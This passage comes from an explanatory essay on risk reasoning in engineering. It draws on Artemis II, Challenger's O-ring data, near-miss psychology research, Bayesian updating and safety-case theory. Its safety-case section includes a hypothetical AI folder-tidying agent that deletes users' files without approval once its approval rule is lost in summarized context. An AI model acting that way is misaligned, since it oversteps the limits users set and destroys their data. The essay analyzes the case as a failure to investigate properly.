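Even some supporters thought the flight was risky. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised on the investigation, called the risk moderate. He took some comfort from a composite structure under the Avcoat that had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests, although its designers had not intended it as a backup. Ed Pope, a materials expert outside the investigation, said in *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* (Scientific American, 2026) that the mission would probably succeed, but he put the chance of a heat-shield failure between 1 in 5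 and 1 in 50.

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and its crew returned safely nine days later. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reported that the shield had held up perfectly. After a longer inspection, NASA counted nine spots where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the shield's performance was in line with its predictions.

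The safe return barely narrows Pope's range. If the risk was 1 in 50, the crew had a 98% chance of coming home, and if it was 1 in 5, they still had an 80% chance. Even people who thought the flight reckless expected it to succeed. Camarda told Wattles that he did too, but his main fear was that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this worry, saying that people who get lucky can convince themselves they are better than they are.

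The number of damaged spots is more informative than the landing. Camarda's argument implied that the new path would leave the damage roughly unchanged, while NASA's implied that it would reduce the damage. The number fell by more than 90%, on a shield with no permeable areas. This result supports NASA's explanation and could have contradicted it, although NASA did the counting itself and is still analyzing samples.

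This result supports NASA's analysis of the physics more than its decision to put four people on board for the test. Camarda had wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first, and a good result cannot show that he was wrong to ask. NASA's decision should be judged on what it knew in January 2026, and on that evidence flying with a crew was defensible but not clearly right. NASA could reproduce the cause in the laboratory and had a change that addressed it, which is much more than it had for foam before the loss of Columbia. But its model could not predict the failure people feared most, and NASA could no longer replace the heat shield without a long delay.

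Before the flight, The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* used Vaughan's term to discuss the heat shield. The term fits only partly. NASA accepted the deviation for one flight but did not come to regard char loss as normal, and it has made the Avcoat for Artemis III more permeable.

### Judging a decision by its result

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) measured outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how each had turned out. In one case, a doctor operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation might kill him. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. When asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings, they tended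 to say no, but their ratings still showed the effect.

In ordinary life, a bad outcome can be a fair reason to suspect a bad decision, because it may show that the decision-maker overlooked something. Baron and Hershey largely ruled out this justification for judging decisions by their outcomes by giving the students the same information as the decision-maker.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, examined how people judge a success that depended on luck. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss.

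Participants rated the manager whose mission had a near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both more highly than the one whose mission failed. If they had been judging the decisions, they should have marked the manager down for the near miss, which exposed a flaw that the success did not. NASA employees and contractors showed the same pattern as students, so experience with space projects evidently did not remove it.

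The result suggests one reason near misses lead to so little change. An organization that rates managers this way will promote people who took a bad risk and got away with it, and will have no reason to ask them what went wrong. Dillon and Tinsley called this a missed opportunity for learning. They did not follow real managers' careers, so the effect on promotions is an inference.

### Near misses that reassure and near misses that alarm

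Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether a near miss also changes what people do. Participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover onward in bad weather or wait. According to their online supplement, everyone saw data on how often the rover failed, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A participant may accept the stated chance of failure and still feel safer after reading that earlier drives ended well.

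Dillon and Tinsley also considered a more charitable explanation, that someone who learns the rover survived several storms might reasonably conclude it is tougher than the failure data suggested. Probability theory can be used to calculate how far survival should lower the estimated risk of failure, which depends on how reliable the original estimate was. The experiment shows that near-miss information increased risk-taking, but this alone does not show that every participant who took the risk was irrational.

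Near misses do not always make people bolder. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared two ways of interpreting near misses, excluding disasters averted through skill or a last-minute rescue. Their scenarios involved a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

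People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next hazard and took fewer precautions. The researchers call this a *resilient* near miss, because it makes the system look robust. The effect reversed, and people took more precautions, when they saw the event as a disaster that almost happened, which the researchers call a *vulnerable* near miss. The pattern held in groups with different amounts of real experience with the hazards.

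Many events can be read as evidence of either safety or danger. In an article for PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, the researchers give the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe there or that only the trees saved it. In *How near misses*, Dillon-Merrill (2020) concluded that giving people accurate figures for the cost and probability of a disaster may not be enough to make them act. People who have been through different near misses will weigh the same figures differently.

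Artemis I illustrates this ambiguity. NASA emphasized that a crew would have been safe, that the cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit and that the shield's thermal performance had exceeded expectations. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield expert with more than 30 years at NASA, told Wattles that a capsule losing large chunks of its shield was on the verge of failing, and compared it to standing at the edge of a cliff in fog. NASA interpreted the flight as evidence of resilience, while Rasky interpreted the same shield damage as evidence of vulnerability.

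The experiments imply that people who hear NASA's description will be more willing to fly again than people who hear Rasky's. They cannot show which description was right, because that depended on how deep the cracks could go and what lay underneath, which engineers had to find out by testing. Organizations should be careful about using the 2012 result as a general rule for improving safety, because describing every near miss as an almost-disaster would make people more cautious regardless of how large the danger was.

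### Airlines and NASA projects

Real organizations have more at stake than people reading a scenario. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern in aviation records, using a statistical model to test whether US airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

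An airline might therefore react strongly to a fire in flight but learn nothing from a less obvious fault that could have been just as deadly in worse weather. This fits the laboratory results well, since an obvious danger makes a near miss look like a disaster that almost happened. It also fits the history of the O-rings and the foam, because most of the damage before each shuttle's last flight did not look dramatic.

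The airline study has a great advantage over the experiments because it measures later safety instead of opinions. But the researchers could not assign near misses to airlines at random. An obvious near miss may bring in regulators and reporters as well as worry the airline's own staff, and any of these could have caused the improvement. The improvement could also be due to chance, since an airline that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Chance would not easily explain why airlines improved after one kind of near miss and not the other, so that contrast is the most persuasive part of the study.

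Madsen and his colleagues also found that recognition of near misses at NASA increased when the organization emphasized a project's significance and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) likewise treats the messages that staff hear from their organization as something managers can change.

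The finding is encouraging because such messages take little effort. But the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, since leaders who talk about safety may run better projects in other ways. The finding also makes near-miss counts harder to use as a measure of danger. If a new manager persuades staff to take near misses seriously, the recorded number will rise even if the work is no more dangerous. A low count may only mean that people are treating near misses as successes, as the experiments would lead one to expect.

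A 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues covered 33 studies of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found consistent evidence of it in all five industries. They infer that the pattern comes from how organizations manage risk under competitive pressure, whatever their industry.

The review makes it unlikely that normalization of deviance is peculiar to NASA, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern is common. Researchers usually study the pattern where they expect to find it, so their studies will include many examples and few organizations that lacked it. Accident records have the same selection problem, and adding more industries does not solve it. To estimate how common the pattern is, researchers would need to sample organizations or decisions without knowing in advance how they had dealt with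 anomalies.

### From written scenarios to review meetings

Random assignment is the main strength of the experiments. If two groups read about the same decision and only the outcome differs, the outcome must have caused any difference in their ratings beyond chance. An accident inquiry cannot isolate the effect of the outcome in this way, because nobody can rerun the October 2002 foam review with a different ending to the flight before it.

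Written scenarios are less reliable for estimating how strong the effect would be in practice. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared people who had been through hurricanes with people who answered questions about hypothetical ones, and found that the hypothetical disasters provoked stronger reactions. If the same is true of near misses, the experiments could get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size.

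Scenarios also leave out most of what happens in a flight review. A participant reads a few paragraphs and answers alone, while NASA's engineers had colleagues who could challenge them. Discussion might correct an individual's bias, or strengthen it if everyone in the room shares it. Even the experiments with NASA staff do not show which happens, because they did not test the meetings in which staff make decisions.

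The larger difference is that the experimenters decide what counts as luck. They tell participants that chance prevented a disaster, so anyone who treats the event as a success has ignored something they were told. Real engineers have to work out for themselves whether they were lucky. Thiokol's staff, who had test results in favor of the eroded O-rings, failed to recognize a near miss more than they dismissed one. The experiments probably understate this difficulty, since even people who were told about the luck gave it little weight.

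Dillon and Tinsley's basic result has held up in several settings, from spacecraft to cruises, but the same few researchers did much of this work. In a later overview of the research, Tinsley credits Dillon and Madsen as essential collaborators. The repeated results show that the effect does not depend on one story about a spacecraft, but a repetition by an unconnected team would be more convincing because that team would be less likely to share the original researchers' assumptions about what a near miss is and how to describe one. The airline records provide a partial check because they do not depend on how anyone words a scenario, although two of the same researchers classified the incidents.

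## Probability theory: how far anomalies and successes should move a safety estimate

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, and officials took comfort from that record. A short calculation shows how little it proved. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

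(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

A shuttle with a 12% risk of disaster on every flight would still have had a 1-in-20 chance of a perfect record.

NASA's managers told Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% at a risk of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at 1 in 100,000, so the record was only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

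The managers did not base their figure on experience with other rockets either. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, said "Statistics don't count for anything," as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

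Feynman also explained that troubles and near failures provide better evidence of the risk. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, engineers would see nothing but perfect flights, but at a much higher risk they should see such problems within a reasonable number of flights, as NASA had. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' risk estimate than under the managers', but by then NASA had been seeing burned O-rings for years.

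How far a success should lower a risk estimate depends on how much data the estimate is based on. If a 10% failure risk comes from one failure in ten rover drives, five more safe drives lower it to 1 in 15, or about 7%. If it comes from 100 failures in 1,000 drives, five more safe drives leave it at almost exactly 10%. In the experiment with a simulated Mars rover, people who read about earlier near misses were more willing to drive on in bad weather. That was reasonable only if they had grounds to think that the estimate of failure risk was based on little data.

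### Adding up anomalies

*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that a system has a serious flaw, or odds of 1 to 19, and that a certain anomaly is twice as likely if the flaw exists. Each such anomaly then doubles the odds of a flaw, provided that the anomalies are independent.

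| Anomalies so far | Odds of a serious flaw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

A reviewer who starts again from 5% for each anomaly never puts the probability of a serious flaw above 9.5%. Each review is correct given that starting point, so the reviewer can truthfully report five times that a serious flaw is unlikely. The mistake is starting each review from 5% instead of from the previous review's estimate. Reviewers at NASA went further and treated damage as more acceptable when it resembled earlier damage, which moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

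The calculation should also include clean flights. If the anomaly turns up on 20% of flights when the flaw exists and on 10% when it doesn't, a flight without one has a likelihood ratio of 80% to 90%, or about 0.89, so it takes about six clean flights to cancel one anomaly. Five anomalies in 20 flights would therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 22%, not to the 63% we would get by counting only the anomalies. That is still more than four times the starting figure, and more than twice the forgetful reviewer's highest possible estimate.

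Anomalies that share a cause raise the probability of a flaw less than independent ones do. If five odd readings all come from one bad batch of sensors, the first may be informative, but the other four would have followed whether or not the system had a flaw. Each of those four has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the probability stays near 9.5%. If the later anomalies share a cause with the first only in part, and each has a ratio of 1.2, the five together raise the probability to 18%.

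But the shared cause may be the flaw itself. Thiokol's engineers saw damage in different joints and at different points around the rings, so it looked random. Roger Boisjoly and three co-authors recall in the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers looked for a cause after each incident and applied a fix, after which the problem either went away or a new one appeared. The engineers suspected the putty because it varied enough to explain the scattered damage, but nobody approved the tests they asked for. Treating the incidents separately was reasonable at first, but by 1985 there were enough of them that the possibility of a common weakness in the joint needed its own estimate.

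An explanation can rightly reduce an anomaly's weight to nothing. Suppose that a harmless cause produces the anomaly on 10% of flights in any case, and that the flaw, if it exists, produces it on another 10%. The ratio before any investigation is 2. Engineers then investigate and report that this anomaly had the harmless cause:

- If they would never give that answer when the flaw was responsible, the ratio falls to 1, and they can set the anomaly aside.
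- If they would wrongly give it 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.3.
- If they would give it every time, their report tells nobody anything, and the ratio is still 2.

A reassuring explanation is strong evidence of safety only if the investigation would probably have found something else had the system been dangerous. NASA's conclusion that the gouges on STS-45 were "most likely orbital debris" is weak evidence, because staff could have written the same words whatever had hit the wing. An explanation also has to show that the problem is harmless. Thiokol showed convincingly how gas burned through the putty to the O-rings, but this described the flaw without giving any reason to stop worrying about it.

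### O-ring damage and temperature

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the O-ring records in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data that existed the night before the Challenger launch. They had inspection results for 23 of the 24 earlier flights, since the boosters from the other had been lost at sea. Each shuttle had six field joints, which gave them 138 joints at temperatures from 53 to 81 degrees Fahrenheit.

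Their introduction, which Cherry reprints for statistics students in *Challenger*, describes a graph of the seven flights with *thermal distress* in a field joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used that term for erosion, blow-by or excessive heating. The seven points formed a rough U, with more distress at both ends of the temperature range, and people concluded that the history showed no effect of temperature. They had left out the other 16 flights because they thought flights without damage contained no information.

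Including those flights shows that thermal distress was much more common on colder launches. All four flights below 65 degrees had it, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with distress would be about 1 in 250. Cherry adds that the U shape depended heavily on one flight at 75 degrees with two distressed O-rings, and wonders how people would have read the graph if only one O-ring had been distressed.

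Dalal and his colleagues used *logistic regression*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. In its simplest form, the curve for the probability *p* of erosion in a joint at temperature *t* is

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*

where the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that erosion becomes more likely in the cold. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure for the National Space Transportation System* fitted a very similar model and obtained 8.3 − 0.17*t* for joints checked at 200 psi. This formula gives an erosion probability of about 1% per joint at 75 degrees, 13% at 60, 33% at 53 and 95% at 31, the temperature forecast for Challenger.

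Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so the Council multiplied the probabilities of the steps that led to disaster. Gas had got past 7 of the 24 primary rings that it eroded, in field and nozzle joints together. In 2 of those 7 joints it had also damaged the secondary ring. For one field joint at 31 degrees, the chance of reaching that point was therefore

0.95 × 7/24 × 2/7 ≈ 0.079

The final step was to estimate the chance that a damaged secondary ring would fail. Nobody had data on this because none had failed in flight. If the chance was 1 in 4, the risk of losing the shuttle through any of its six field joints was about 11%. The same calculation gives 1.6% at 60 degrees. The Council meant its figures only to illustrate the method, but Dalal and his colleagues got similar results. They estimated the probability of catastrophic failure as at least 13% at 31 degrees and at least 2%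 at 60. Both groups used the same flights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Council also found that, in field joints, gas got past 29% of the primary rings that had eroded but only 1.5% of those that had not. Anyone who treated erosion and blow-by (gas getting past a ring) as independent would have underestimated how often they happened together.

### Extrapolation and hindsight

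No shuttle had flown below 53 degrees, so any estimate at 31 degrees depends on the shape of a curve 22 degrees beyond the data. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls this an "enormous extrapolation". *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) fits six models to the same records to measure how much the curve's shape affects the estimate. It gives the models equal weights at first, then revises the weights using the data.

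| Model of erosion | Average estimate per joint at 31°F | Weight after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic curve | 90% | 29% |
| Probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic curve with leak-check pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic curve with temperature squared | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

The first five models almost coincide over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown and differ only in the cold, so the flight records could not be used to choose between them. Dalal and his colleagues, who relied on a logistic curve alone, had obtained an average erosion probability of 88%, with a range of 50% to 100%. Draper's combined estimate had the same average but a wider range, from 33% to 100%. He judged that the whole flight history provided about as much information as observing a single joint at 31 degrees. Michael Lavine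 had raised this objection in 1991. By Draper's account, Lavine assumed little more than that cold never reduces the risk, and could conclude only that the erosion probability was between one-third and 1.

This is a serious criticism of any precise figure for the risk at 31 degrees, but it does not help the case for launching. Draper noted that the wider range made it even more probable that the risk exceeded any acceptable level. A model in which temperature had no effect would have justified a launch, but the data practically ruled it out. Managers at the teleconference took inconclusive evidence as a reason to go ahead, although such uncertainty about a possible disaster was a reason to wait.

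Hindsight is harder to correct for. Statisticians who study Challenger know to plot temperature, but the engineers also had putty, leak checks and assembly faults to consider. Someone who tests ten possible causes has a fair chance of finding one that fits by luck, so a 1-in-250 coincidence is weaker evidence after a long search. But Boisjoly had singled out cold a year earlier and had a physical reason to suspect it.

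Boisjoly and his co-authors were answering Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, who had argued that the engineers could have stopped the launch with one good graph of damage against temperature. They replied that the engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them, along with other data, in September 1985 and received nothing. O-ring temperatures also took work to produce, because they depend on several days of weather. The rings on flight 51-C, for example, were at 53 degrees when the air was at about 66. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers' charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two past flights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a graph of seven flights shaped the discussion.

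Their reply clears the engineers of incompetence, but not the shuttle program, which had enough time to calculate two dozen temperatures in the four months between Boisjoly's request and the launch.

The engineers also had some evidence that the O-rings could seal in the cold. Boisjoly and his co-authors mention four ground firings of the booster at 47 to 50 degrees, in which the O-rings held without erosion or blow-by. The Council's curve would predict erosion in about half of those joints. Either the curve is too steep or the ground tests differed in some important way. The second is plausible, since the Council's table lists no leak-check pressure for ground tests, and on the flight boosters the leak check helped open the paths through the putty. But a fair analysis in January 1986 would have had to address those tests, which a graph of flights alone leaves out.

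### Accident precursor analysis

*Accident precursor analysis* estimates how close each anomaly came to disaster as it occurs, so engineers don't have to wait for a statistical trend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for equipment failures at nuclear plants. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. According to a description of NASA's handbook on the method, at least two earlier events were precursors of the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

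Such an analysis of the O-ring figures might have given NASA an estimate of the risk. In 23 flights, gas had both eroded and passed the primary ring in two field joints. If the secondary ring then had a 2 in 7 chance of being damaged, and a damaged ring had a 1 in 4 chance of failing, each incident had about a 7% chance of destroying the shuttle. Together, the two incidents give 0.14 expected losses in 23 flights, or roughly 1 in 160 flights. If a damaged secondary ring would fail only 1 time in 20, the estimate becomes 1 in 800. Both estimates are crude, but they come from flights that all landed safely, and even the lower one is more than 100 times the risk that managers quoted to Feynman.

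NASA developed its own version of accident precursor analysis on the shuttle orbiter. In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues say it connects risk models, which often rely on historical or generic failure rates, with anomalies, which show how the particular system is failing. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* explains that a mismatch between the two gives NASA's engineers an early sign that they are underestimating a risk.

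NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) sets out a procedure in which analysts consider what each anomaly might lead to in other circumstances. They use calculation and discussion to pick out the anomalies that could have worse consequences next time. For the foam that dented a booster ring on STS-112, they would have had to ask what the same piece would do if it hit a wing.

The method's estimate can be no more accurate than its unmeasured inputs, such as the chance that a secondary O-ring would fail or the FAA's assumption that 99 of 100 crews would recover from a false MCAS activation. The anomalies also have to be included, and O-ring erosion was missing from the booster project's official list.

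### Conservative Bayesian inference

Every calculation with Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and people who want to launch can choose a favorable one. Researchers in software reliability developed *conservative Bayesian inference* partly to limit that choice. They work on systems such as reactor shutdown software, which should fail so rarely that testers may never see a failure.

The method asks assessors for only as much prior belief as they can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. For example, they might be 90% confident that a system has no flaw that could cause a disaster. They need not say how dangerous it would be if they were wrong. Call their doubt *D*, here 10%, and let *x* be the chance of disaster on each flight if the flaw exists. After *n* safe flights, the chance of losing the next one is

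*D* × *x* × (1 − *x*)^*n* ÷ [1 − *D* + *D* × (1 − *x*)^*n*]

The analyst then finds the value of *x* that makes this chance as large as possible. The chance is small when *x* is very large, because the flaw would almost certainly have caused a loss already, and also when *x* is tiny, because the flaw would hardly matter. After 24 safe flights, the worst value is about 4%, which is high enough to worry about but low enough that the flaw could have caused no loss so far.

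If someone had put the chance of a fatal flaw at 10% before the first launch, the chance of losing the 25th flight could be as high as 1 in 620. To justify the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 in this way, someone would have had to be 99.93% sure before the first launch that the shuttle had no fatal flaw, and the 24 flights would have added very little to that confidence.

Critics can fairly object that the worst case is seldom the true one, and that an organization that always assumed it would approve very few new systems. Assessors can reach a less pessimistic estimate if they give evidence about how a flaw would behave, which is a reasonable requirement. A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, and Thiokol's engineers warned the night before Challenger's launch that it would not.

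Anomalies raise the risk estimate by raising the probability that the system has a serious flaw. Suppose the system cannot fail without such a flaw, and the engineers began by putting its probability at 5%. After 24 safe flights, their worst-case risk for the next one is about 1 in 1,300. If they have also seen five independent anomalies, and flights without anomalies do little to offset them, the probability of a flaw rises from 5% to 63% and the worst-case risk is about 1 in 60. A reviewer who goes back to 5% after each anomaly never estimates a worst-case risk above about 1 in 650.

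## Safety-case theory: when an anomaly has been answered and when it has been explained away

Engineers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an anomaly should lower their confidence in a system, but they must also judge whether their response to it justifies restoring that confidence. A safety case helps because it sets out the claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them, so a reviewer can check which of these the anomaly undermines.

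### How an anomaly enters the argument

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) described a method now known as *eliminative argumentation*. The method uses Francis Bacon's idea that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only if it removes a particular doubt.

The researchers distinguish three types of defeater:

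- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to a claim.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to think that a piece of evidence is not valid.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a circumstance in which the evidence could be right and the conclusion still wrong.

Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the claim. If Tweety is a bat, that undermines the evidence. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, that undercuts the inference, because Tweety is a bird but may not be able to fly yet.

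Their longer example is a keypad on a medical device. The manufacturer claims that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Its evidence is a design review in which experts found no ambiguities, and logs that contain no user errors. If a nurse then enters 70 instead of 10 because the 7 looks like a 1, the mistake rebuts the claim directly. If investigators find that other nurses had made the same mistake and the device had failed to record it, that finding also undermines the logs. And if the nurse was working in a dim ward, while the earlier users all had good light, the incident undercuts the inference from error-free logs to unambiguous markings.

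How the manufacturer classifies the incident determines how much it has to recheck. If it treats the mistake only as a counterexample, it may redraw one key and stop. But if the logs were incomplete, every other claim that relies on them is also in doubt. If the manufacturer records "user error" and closes the file, it never checks the safety case against the incident.

Goodenough and colleagues list six specific doubts about the keypad claim and treat four of them as eliminated. They write this as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a *Baconian probability*. It is not a fraction, and it has little or nothing to do with how likely the claim is to be true. The two remaining doubts are whether the users in the logs were typical and whether the conditions were. The dim ward falls under these open doubts. Engineers can use the list of open doubts to see where trouble may come from.

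The count is less useful, because the manufacturer could think up 90 trivial doubts, dismiss them all and report 94|96 with the same two still open. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, warns that "confidence-inflating" defeaters often weaken the evaluation of safety cases.

### What an open doubt does to the conclusion

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires that, before a safety case is accepted, reviewers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

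Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, traced how a doubt spreads through a safety argument. Each claim is true, false or *unsupported*. When a reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the case, the affected claim becomes unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. This happens even if nobody has investigated the doubt yet. The top claim does not become false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. An anomaly can therefore leave the safety claim unsupported without showing that the system is dangerous.

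This rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim the system is safe, as Thiokol's engineers expected before Challenger's last launch. Roger Boisjoly could not prove that cold O-rings would fail, but under Assurance 2.0 his doubt alone would have left the claim of safety unsupported until someone answered it.

Engineers can close a doubt in three ways. They can refute it with evidence, confirm it and change the system or the argument, or accept it as a *residual risk* and write down why the risk is tolerable.

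Accepting a doubt as a residual risk is the easiest way of resolving it to abuse. The formal rules of Assurance 2.0 treat a doubt that reviewers accept this way the same as one they have shown to be false, so the top claim can become true again. The only safeguard is the written justification, which people have to judge for themselves. NASA's reviewers also wrote justifications when they classed foam loss as an accepted risk, so they could have closed the foam anomalies under these rules too.

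As a partial remedy, *Defeater Cards* suggests that whoever dismisses a defeater should record the reason, the possible severity and the assumptions behind the decision, so that reviewers can reassess it if those assumptions stop holding.

### Telling an answer from a rationalization

An answer to an anomaly gives reviewers a reason to trust the system again. A rationalization could have been written whatever had happened. Five questions help to separate them:

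1. Does the explanation make a prediction that someone then checks?
2. Did the engineers fix the acceptance criterion before they saw the result?
3. Is the original requirement still the standard?
4. Does the explanation cover earlier anomalies as well?
5. Would any observation reopen the question?

The questions about prediction and reopening rest on published work. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, and checking a prediction is a good way to get such evidence. *Defeater Cards* provides for reopening. The other three questions are a synthesis from the accident records, not from safety-case theory. Thiokol set its erosion limit after finding erosion, NASA compared new foam strikes with old ones instead of with the specification, and both organizations tended to explain incidents one at a time.

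A hypothetical AI agent tidies shared folders. In the safety case, its developer claims that the agent never deletes a file without the user's approval, and in 5,000 tests it never did. In its first month on sale, the agent handles 200,000 sessions and deletes files without approval in three of them. The users restore everything from backups. Before the release, an employee had reported an unapproved deletion in a session of only four messages, and the developer had blamed it on a mistake by the employee.

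A manager replies that the three users gave ambiguous instructions and that three deletions in 200,000 sessions is rare enough. An engineer notices that all three conversations had grown so long that the software had summarized the older messages, and the summary left out the rule about approval. About 500 sessions that month were that long, so the deletion rate among them was 0.6%. She predicts about 12 deletions in 2,000 long test sessions with the current software, and none once it is changed to always keep the rule. Her team agrees beforehand that even one deletion after the change will count as failure. The team then gets 11 deletions with the old version and none with the new one.

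| Question | Manager's reply | Engineer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone check a prediction? | No | Yes: 12 deletions expected, 11 found |
| Did the criterion come first? | No, "rare enough" came after the deletions | Yes, no deletions in 2,000 sessions |
| Is the original requirement still the standard? | No | Yes |
| Does the reply cover earlier anomalies? | Only by blaming the employee too | No |
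| Would any observation reopen the question? | None that he has named | Yes, a deletion in a short session |

The engineer's reply is far better, and the developer should release her repair. But her explanation does not cover the deletion in the employee's four-message session. A deletion in such a short session is enough to reopen the question, so the doubt has to remain even though the repair worked. The test was also weaker than the requirement, because a fault that occurs on average once in 2,000 sessions has a 37% chance of not appearing in 2,000 test sessions.

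A reply can pass one of these tests and still leave the danger in place. Thiokol tested its explanation of the O-ring erosion but had abandoned the requirement that no gas reach the rings. Engineers may sometimes be right to relax a requirement, but they then need evidence that the looser limit is safe. That evidence should not depend on the anomaly having happened, so they can't use the fact that it did no harm.

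The question about reopening is compatible with Assurance 2.0, in which Bloomfield and colleagues want confidence so strong that no credible new information would change it. Reviewers can describe a contrary observation even if they are confident they will never see one, and if they can't describe one, they have not looked for it.

### The Nimrod safety case

The people who write a safety case can build in the assumption they are supposed to test. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and everyone on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his remit, which included the aircraft's safety case and the responses to earlier incidents that might have revealed the risk.

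The safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from Haddon-Cave's 2009 review in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the fire risk from a hot duct and from the equipment added for air-to-air refueling. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, says earlier incidents should have been a "wake up call", although the review called them only potentially relevant.

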